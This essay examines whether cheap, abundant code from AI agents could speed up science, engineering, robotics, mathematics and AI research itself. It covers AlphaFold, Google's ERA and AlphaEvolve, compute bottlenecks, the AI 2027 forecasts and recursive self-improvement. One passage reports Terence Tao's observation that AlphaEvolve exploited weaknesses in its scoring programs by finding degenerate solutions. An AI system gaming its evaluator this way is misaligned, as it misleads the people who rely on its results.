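*Why Software Automation Is Hard* considers whether a team could let its code become tangled and then replace it, if agents can rewrite almost any program overnight. The port of Bun shows that this is now plausible. But Sumner had years of tests to check whether the replacement worked, and he kept the old design so that his team would still understand the code. If agents wrote a program quickly and nobody fully understands it, the tangled code may be the only complete record of what the program is supposed to do.

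## Can software replace experiments and physical construction?

Unlimited software would add little to an economy directly, so a large gain would have to come from using software to improve everything else, such as medicines, machines and buildings. Software can do this by analysing measurements, simulating physical tests instead of running them, searching for better designs, or controlling the finished machines.

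Software control has already given physical technology some new abilities. Branstetter, Drev and Kwon (2015), in *Get With the Program*, mention the F-117, a military aircraft that cannot fly without its onboard computers. Its flat panels scatter radar but make it unstable, so the computers have to adjust its controls many times a second, which no number of pilots could do.

Simulation comes closest to replacing experiments. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992, and its laboratories have since used simulations to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. They check the simulations against records of more than 1,000 earlier explosions and against new, smaller experiments. The simulations therefore replace further tests of designs that had already worked, which is much easier than replacing the first test of a new design.

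### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, replaced a laboratory procedure on a huge scale. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. A computer can't try every possible shape, because a protein of moderate size has about 10^300 of them.

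AlphaFold compares a protein's amino acid sequence with those of similar proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines this information with patterns from known structures to predict the protein's shape, and gives a confidence score for each part.

In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had found but not yet published, AlphaFold's second version had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories were adding about 14,000 structures a year to the public archive, and at that rate they would have needed some 14,000 years to produce as many. But the predictions vary in quality. When DeepMind published its predictions for human proteins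 in 2021, experiments covered 17% of the amino acids in those proteins, and AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%.

AlphaFold passes the first part of the test for a qualitative advance as the spreadsheet did, through an enormous gain in speed. It also passes the second, since other researchers soon used its ideas in programs that design new proteins. But it did not depend on abundant code. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over five decades. A common estimate of the average cost is around $100,000 per structure, so replacing them would cost about $17 billion, and cheaper programming would not have reduced that cost.

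Medicines have followed more slowly. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu and his colleagues reported using AlphaFold's predicted structures of two receptors to pick promising molecules from very large virtual collections. They tested hundreds of these molecules in the laboratory and found active ones about as often as when they used experimental structures. In 2023 Insilico Medicine reported using AlphaFold to find a molecule that binds to a protein linked to liver cancer. This took 30 days and required making only seven compounds.

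But binding to a protein is an early step in developing a drug. No regulator appears to have approved a drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company founded in 2021 to develop drugs with AI, had no drug on the market five years later. Five years is a short time in drug development, so this does not mean the approach has failed. Still, a company cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking that protein will help patients, or whether the drug will damage their livers.

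### Searching for programs by score

Much scientific software does more modest work, such as cleaning up data or making forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), that writes such programs. A language model writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it to try to raise the score. ERA keeps every version and usually continues from one of the best, but it also returns to versions it has explored less, so it can leave an approach that has stopped improving.

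One task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories. The hard part is removing differences caused by the equipment while keeping those caused by biology. ERA tried 87 approaches, and 40 of them beat every method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the top published method, partly because it joined two existing methods, a combination that first appeared in the 429th attempt. Aygün and colleagues then had ERA combine methods in pairs, and 24 of the 55 combinations beat both the methods they came from. This is the kind of recombination Weitzman described, with a computer testing the combinations.

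ERA also forecast American hospital admissions for COVID-19. Over the 2024–25 season its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. But ERA's forecasts were made after the season, from data available in May 2025, whereas the other teams had to use each week's figures as they arrived. The paper's claim that 14 ERA models beat the official forecast comes from a separate comparison of only three weeks of forecasts.

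A revised version of the paper tests whether the search is better than making many independent attempts. With five language models and two tasks, 128 attempts that built on earlier ones beat the best of 1,000 independent attempts in nine of the ten comparisons, although some of the differences were small. On a flu forecasting task with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the search's error was 21% lower.

These are useful gains, but nearly 300 tools for combining single-cell data already existed, and the new ones do the same job better. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive model from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes.

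AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a similar loop to search for algorithms and mathematical constructions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores new versions. The system adds only the best correct programs to its collection, while keeping some variety so that the search does not settle on one design too early.

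AlphaEvolve's best-known early result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed. Google reported that a scheduling rule it found had recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in the company's data centres. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer in most and improved on it in several. Other researchers have used it to prove new limits on how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

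Both systems need a score that a computer can calculate because they make hundreds or thousands of attempts, and later attempts depend on the results of earlier ones. ERA's scores stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 attempts. Making 1,000 attempts one after another takes about 17 hours if each evaluation takes a minute, but 115 years if each needs a six-week laboratory test. Running tests in parallel would shorten the total time, but fewer attempts could then be based on earlier results.

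The score also has to measure the right thing. Terence Tao, a mathematician who worked on the 67 problems, wrote that AlphaEvolve was very good at exploiting weaknesses in the scoring programs, for example by finding degenerate solutions that should not have counted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid answers, which Fred Brooks would have called essential work.

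### When the shortage is computing power

Some problems already have good programs and need faster computers. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Halving the width of the blocks takes about eight times as much calculation. The European forecasting centre reduced the width from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. By this rule alone, that reduction would take nearly 13,000 times as much calculation.

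*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares performance with computing power in weather forecasting, chess, Go, protein folding and oil exploration. A tenfold increase in the American weather agency's computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in its temperature errors. The error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. The agency's computing power grew by about 50% a year, or tenfold roughly every six years, which was enough for steady improvement. If computing power were fixed, making the forecasting program ten times faster would give a similar improvement, but only once.

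Across the five fields, computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. These percentages exaggerate the role of hardware because satellites, forecasting methods and computers all improved over the same decades, and comparing computing power with performance cannot separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues say their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. As evidence that computing power causes better forecasts, they point out that forecasters test this directly, for instance by giving a model twice as long to run. Such tests show that more computing helps, but not that it explains 94% of the improvement.

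The paper's chess example shows how much programs matter. Chess programs gained about 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power, but the paper also cites a study finding that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. The protein result is even weaker evidence for the effect of computing power, because it depends on only five systems, and AlphaFold's design changed along with its computing power.

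In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network, made ten-day weather forecasts in under a minute on one specialised chip, and it beat the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of the measures tested. It learned from about four decades of reconstructed weather, which combined real observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast greatly reduced the computation needed for each forecast, but it depended on data produced with satellites, weather balloons and supercomputers.

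### Manufacturers that use software

Branstetter and his co-authors looked for the effect of software on physical products in the records of 229 listed companies from 18 countries. The companies made cars and car parts, aircraft and weapons, medical devices, or drugs. Between 1981 and 2005, the share of their patents that concerned software rose from 3.5% to 14.4%. A non-software patent granted in 2004 was also more than three times as likely to cite a software patent as a similar one from 1986, after allowing for the larger number of software patents available to cite.

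Branstetter and colleagues then divided the companies at the median share of software patents and compared how many patents each group obtained for its research spending. The more software-intensive half began to pull ahead in the early 1990s. Between the early 1980s and the late 1990s and early 2000s, its productivity rose by about 40% relative to the other half. Investors also placed a higher value on its research spending. The results were similar when they left out drug companies, compared only American firms, or counted later citations instead of patents.

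Patent counts are hard to interpret here because American courts made software much easier to patent during the same period. A company with many programmers could therefore have obtained more patents without inventing more. Counting citations only partly solves this, since software patents may be cited more often. Well-managed companies may also have both hired programmers and done better research. The 40% figure is therefore better evidence that software and successful research were correlated than of how much one caused the other.

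The comparison of locations is more relevant to cheap programming. Software made up about 7% of the patents from European companies' inventions at home, but about 16% of those from their inventions abroad, mainly in the United States. American companies at home had the same 16% share. The United States had far more software engineers, which suggests that a shortage of them had limited what companies did elsewhere. Bosch's fuel-injection business responded by hiring software engineers, who went from about 150 of its 7,000 research staff in the early 1990s to about 5,000 of 11,000 by the mid-2000s. If coding agents can do some of that work, smaller manufacturers could do what Bosch did without hiring thousands of people. But even with such agents, Bosch would still have needed its other 6,000 researchers to design and test the metal parts.

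### Waiting for the world

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little of a project's time the design can take. Moderna and American government scientists settled its genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. In between, the company had to give it to about 15,000 volunteers, give another 15,000 a placebo, and wait for some of them to catch the disease, a wait that faster computers could not have shortened. The final analysis counted 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group.

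Testing materials can take longer. A steel pipe in a power station may stretch very slowly under heat and pressure, and engineers want to know how it will behave after 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. They usually test the steel for less time under harsher conditions and extrapolate, but the extrapolation also needs measurements from long tests. Factories are also slow to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024.

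Laboratory robots can speed up some of this work. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined its X-ray measurements and concluded that its software had misjudged what the robots made and that none of the materials were new.

A more basic limit is that no calculation on a set of measurements can add to the information they contain about the thing measured, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. Better software can extract information that earlier analysts missed, and AlphaFold shows that there may be a lot of it. But if existing data and knowledge do not establish how a new compound affects the human liver, someone has to measure the effect.

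These limits are somewhat flexible. Vaccines normally took many years before 2020, but the COVID-19 trials were faster because governments paid for companies to overlap stages that usually follow one another. Better software can also improve the drug candidates that enter trials. If one in ten drugs entering human trials succeeds, raising the rate to one in five would produce twice as many medicines from the same number of drugs, without shortening any trial. The evidence so far is mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80% to 90% of molecules discovered with AI passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. This was better than usual. About 40% passed the second stage, which starts to test whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though very few molecules had got that far.

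### Robots

Smith and Sinofsky both expect something new from robotics. Whether cheap code can bring it about depends on what has been holding robots back.

Robots under human control provide the best evidence that the main constraint is software. In 2024 Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn at Stanford presented Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels that cost about $32,000 to build. With a person guiding its arms, it could cook and clean. After about 50 demonstrations of a task, it could do some of these things alone, such as frying a shrimp, but less reliably. The motors and grippers were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the control.

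Simulation has removed much of this constraint for walking. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and his colleagues took less than four minutes to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground by running thousands of simulated copies at once, and the trained controller worked on a real robot. A fall is easy to simulate and score. Both are harder for folding a shirt or plugging in a cable, because the outcome depends on friction, soft materials and small forces, which simulators model poorly.

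The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in a September 2025 essay that robot hands are a hardware problem as well. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and he doubts that robots will become dexterous by learning from videos, which contain no information about touch. He also thinks that large walking robots are unsafe near people, since they need a lot of energy to stay upright and release it when they fall. Mobile ALOHA does not refute his claim about touch, because its operators chose tasks they could do mostly by sight.

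Cost matters in a different way. Suppose that a robot costs $60,000 and runs for 12,000 hours before it wears out, which is $5 an hour. If it works at a quarter of a person's speed, an hour's worth of human work costs $20, before repairs, electricity and supervision. Software that brought it up to human speed would cut this to $5. But if its joints wore out after 3,000 hours, the cost would be $20 again even at full speed. These figures are invented, but the relationship holds for any robot:

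cost per hour of human work = price / (hours of life × speed relative to a person)

Better control can make a big difference while robots are slow and clumsy, but once they improve, durability and price matter more. I think the software view is more convincing for simple tasks in warehouses and kitchens, and the hardware view for work that needs a sensitive hand.

Even where software is the constraint, writing more code may not remove it. Programmers once wrote rules for a robot's movements, but the most capable robots now learn to move from examples. The internet supplied text for language models almost for free, but somebody has to operate a robot to record how it should move. Coding agents can build better simulators and training programs, which may reduce the number of recordings needed, but they cannot supply the data about touch that the recordings lack.

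### Mathematics, which needs no laboratory

Mathematics avoids nearly all of these delays. A proof needs no volunteers or factories, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). This is an example of abundant reasoning rather than abundant programming, and reasoning counts as software in Growiec's broad sense.

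OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. They think at least three of the claimed results would be worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

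About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its internal audit had found the issues. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones, in the proofs that Lean has not checked.

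Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results. OpenAI's September proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, had already raised this concern. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

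Understanding the results has taken longer than producing them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, and a senior mathematician could not follow the solution to one of his favourite problems, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). But Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

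If the main results hold up, they are the strongest evidence so far against the idea that AI produces only more of the same. They answer questions that mathematicians had failed to answer, some for decades, and later proofs can build on them. But mathematicians can build confidently only on what they understand. In December, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reported that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had found the solution to a harder problem inside one of OpenAI's published proofs. The problem, which nobody had set as the model's main task, concerned the minimum size of the circuits that carry out a computation. The proof's importance became clear only when people read it closely.

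## Would unlimited programming speed up AI research?

People train and run AI systems with software, so coding agents that improve this software could lead to better agents, which could then improve it again. Of all the technologies that abundant software might change, AI has the best chance of making a qualitative advance. An agent that can only carry out instructions cannot decide what is worth investigating, no matter how many copies are running. A better successor might be able to, and it could then help develop medicines and machines as well as AI.

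How much unlimited programming would speed up AI research depends on how far thinking can replace equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides research inputs into cognitive work and physical work with equipment. It gives cognitive work an exponent of 0.7, because labour receives about 70% of spending on research and development. With the same laboratories, a thousand times as much thinking would multiply research input by 1,000^0.7, or about 126. But this formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two inputs is 1. If σ were 0.5, the same 70% share would limit the gain to 1/0.3, or 3.3 times, however much thinking was available. AI research may be able to exceed this limit more easily than biology, because its experiments run on computers.

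### The superhuman coder

AI 2027 is a scenario about rapid AI progress, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors. A supporting paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates what a "superhuman coder" would do for an AI company. By the paper's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of this system for each of its human researchers, and each copy would finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. These tasks include writing, running and monitoring experiments but not choosing them, so a superhuman coder would be close to unlimited programming inside an AI laboratory.

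Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress five times as fast. Algorithmic progress means getting more capable AI from the same computing power. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* notes that the team replaced its model in December 2025, but the original reasoning shows what a fivefold gain would require.

If coding became about 100 times faster but people still had to discuss results and wait for experiments to run, most of the gain would come from using computers better.

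| Effect of nearly free coding | Estimated change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Concentrating computing power on the best project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

Suppose a laboratory gives its best team a fifth of its computing power. Today, giving that team all of it would make the team only about 1.5 times as fast, because the computers would often be idle while people wrote the next program. If the next program were ready almost immediately, the team could work about five times as fast. A superhuman coder could also check for bugs before every run and stop failing runs overnight, when nobody is watching.

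Multiplying these estimates gives 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5, which they describe as a guess. If every effect were at the bottom of its range, the product would be 1.9.

Multiplying the effects may exaggerate the total. For example, a team that already wastes little computing power has less to gain from smaller experiments. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same method to a "superhuman AI researcher", which also chooses experiments, they got a speed-up of 417 times. They considered this too high and adopted 25 instead, based mainly on surveys. In one survey, five current or former employees of AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of the speed-up averaged about 5, but their estimates for the separate effects multiplied to 14.

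### What free coding leaves undone

By Amdahl's law, the share of research time spent on coding limits how much unlimited programming could speed up AI research. If coding takes up 30% of that time and nothing else changes, making it instantaneous speeds up research by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. A fivefold gain would require coding to take up 80% of research time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland can accept this arithmetic because they expect the other steps to change too. The formula used earlier for the whole economy can express their disagreement with the Amdahl calculation. With coding's share at 30%, σ = 0.5 gives the same 1.43 times as the Amdahl calculation, and a gain of five times requires σ to be about 0.82. That is higher than the estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for capital and labour, and far above the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues inferred for software production, which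 would give a gain of only 13%. One argument for a higher value is that an AI laboratory can sometimes replace computing power with code, by writing a more efficient program.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* mostly criticises the larger speed-ups, of up to 2,000 times, that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for later systems. The post points out that AI research also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations and testing for safety, and that some of this will be hard to automate. A related discussion, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives an example in which AI is better than people at 190 activities but little help with another 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, research can speed up by at most 100 times.

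Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that even if coding took up half of researchers' time, AI could more than double the pace of research without making coding any faster, if it chose much better experiments so that researchers needed fewer of them. This is right, but a superhuman coder by definition doesn't choose experiments. The reply therefore supports their forecasts for later systems better than it supports the fivefold estimate.

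The post's author later conceded that the Amdahl's law argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of those later systems, which have to be good at far more activities than the author had assumed. This does not change the 1.43 figure.

Research speed seems to depend heavily on choosing experiments well. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times if everyone matched the best researcher only at choosing experiments. The sample is very small, but the answers suggest that a company with unlimited code would still gain a lot from better judgement.

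### The limit from computing power

An AI that did every part of research, including choosing experiments, would still need computers to run them. Tom Davidson examines this limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He supposes that research labour becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed, and gives each of them half the weight, so s = 0.5. His example uses a σ of about 0.83 (he writes it as ρ = −0.2, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)). The gain formula then gives

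(1/(1 − 0.5))^(0.833/0.167) = 2^5 = 32

so research could go 32 times as fast as today but no faster, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were.

The limit depends heavily on σ.

| σ | Maximum speed of research, with computing power fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |

The third row corresponds to an estimate for American manufacturing, which the research group Epoch AI used to argue that rapid progress driven by AI would soon run out. The limit also depends on labour's share. If that share were 30% instead of 50%, the limit at σ = 0.83 would be 6 times.

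Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. Economists usually observe firms in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas he is considering increases of a thousandfold or more. Their estimates are also higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways to work with whatever is plentiful. AI researchers might do that in weeks. The estimates are based on adding more workers, but AI researchers would also become cleverer. If one approach needs too many computers, researchers can try another, since they need only one route to better AI.

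Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than on computing power as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI capability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest AI systems are informative. He answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of such experiments fell, yet algorithms kept improving.

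These are good reasons to distrust a low estimate, but they don't show that σ is high. Davidson prefers a range from about 0.83 up to 1 partly because he finds a limit below 10 times implausible, so he is choosing σ partly to fit the answer he expects. He is tentative about the result, giving a 10% to 40% chance that AI could, within a year and without more hardware, improve algorithms enough to match the gain from a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

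Researchers' impressions suggest that having less computing power would slow their work, but less than proportionally. In an informal poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for the leading companies, whose research uses more computing power.

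Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what companies did. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that time. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power can easily substitute for staff.

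On this measure σ is 2.58, high enough that computing power would not limit progress. But the largest AI systems were growing too, so each experiment near their size needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of that size instead, σ is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

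The second estimate is particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. Under that assumption, a company could run the same number of large experiments every year, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The first estimate has better data, but it ignores the growing size of experiments. Together, the two results are compatible with almost any view about computing power.

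### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI companies now publish some figures on their own use of coding agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code (*RSI Is the New AGI*). Several of the other figures below appear in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), and all of them come from the companies themselves.

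| Measure | Result | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Under 5% before Claude Code, over 80% in May 2026 | Writing code |
| Lines merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Writing code |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own output with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as much | Mixed |
| How often Claude chose a better next research step than a person had | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Choosing what to do |
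| Share of OpenAI's research computing that its internal coding agents used | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | Use of coding tools |

The first two rows show how much code Claude writes, which is a poor measure of research, just as lines of code were a poor guide to releases on GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

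The fourfold gain is employees' estimate of their own speedup. According to gentic.news, it was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. A separate survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced open-source developers down, although they believed it had made them faster.

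Only the fourth row is directly about judgement. Choosing the next step in a research session is part of choosing experiments, and a rise from 51% to 64% in five months is substantial. But each step is a small decision within a project that somebody has already chosen. According to gentic.news's summary of the report, people were still better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

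Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a document released with a model, found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This is the company's own assessment, but it is what Amdahl's law would predict if coding had taken up less than half of the work.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim covers more than writing code, since research tasks include running experiments and interpreting them. People still direct the system and set OpenAI's research priorities, and Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

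A chart from OpenAI's report, which Willison reproduced, shows that the median researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing per day in February 2026 and about $600 per day by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI probably considers the tools useful if it spends this much on them, but the spending is weak evidence of how much faster the research went.

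### Would each improvement lead to a larger one?

A one-time speed-up, even a fivefold one, is different from progress that keeps accelerating. Acceleration requires each improvement in AI to produce at least as large an improvement in the next generation. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI companies are to this point, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

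The efficiency of algorithms and the resources that go into AI research have both recently grown about threefold each year. Cunningham and colleagues infer that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. From the relationship between computing power and scores, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the index. An AI that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% to add another point, because 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1. If it raises productivity by less, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

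One estimate of the actual productivity gain per point uses the two most recent years of Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

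The true figure may be much lower than 9%, since staff time is only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of the total input and σ is 1, making staff four times as productive raises research output by about 1.6 times, or 3% a point. But the rate could also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last six points, the recent rate would be 26% a point, well above the threshold.

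The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Two of the co-authors call the calculation "very loose" in a note, METR (2026), and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They ask AI companies to publish more, including their spending on experiments and on running AI for research.

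The pace of progress alone would not show whether AI improvements are amplifying one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this by comparing how strongly improvements feed back into further progress with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In that model, improvements can start to amplify one another before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without any amplification.

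More copies of the same AI would not have the same effect as a more capable one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains that let a computer do more of the work AI can already do from gains that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. Cheap code is mainly the first kind of gain, which becomes less and less valuable if the tasks left to people limit overall progress. The paper's model omits the computing power needed for experiments, so it covers only part of what limits AI research.

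Cunningham and colleagues also expect uneven progress within AI research, with the largest gains in work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. AlphaEvolve, for example, found changes that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. Some of these improvements have low limits, since perfect code can only double the speed of a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency.

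Other improvements may depend on having more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that past algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large AI systems. This weakens Davidson's argument based on the past ten years, since the new algorithms may have helped only because training runs kept growing. Revenue and investment from better AI can help pay for more computers, but buying chips and building data centres takes much longer than changing a program.

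Even if AI research sped up, research in general might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful across the economy, and AI might gain the narrow ones much faster. Narrow abilities could still lead to broad ones. They suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise a test score, might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. An AI that learned this way could do useful work in fields with little data, which more copies of today's systems could not.
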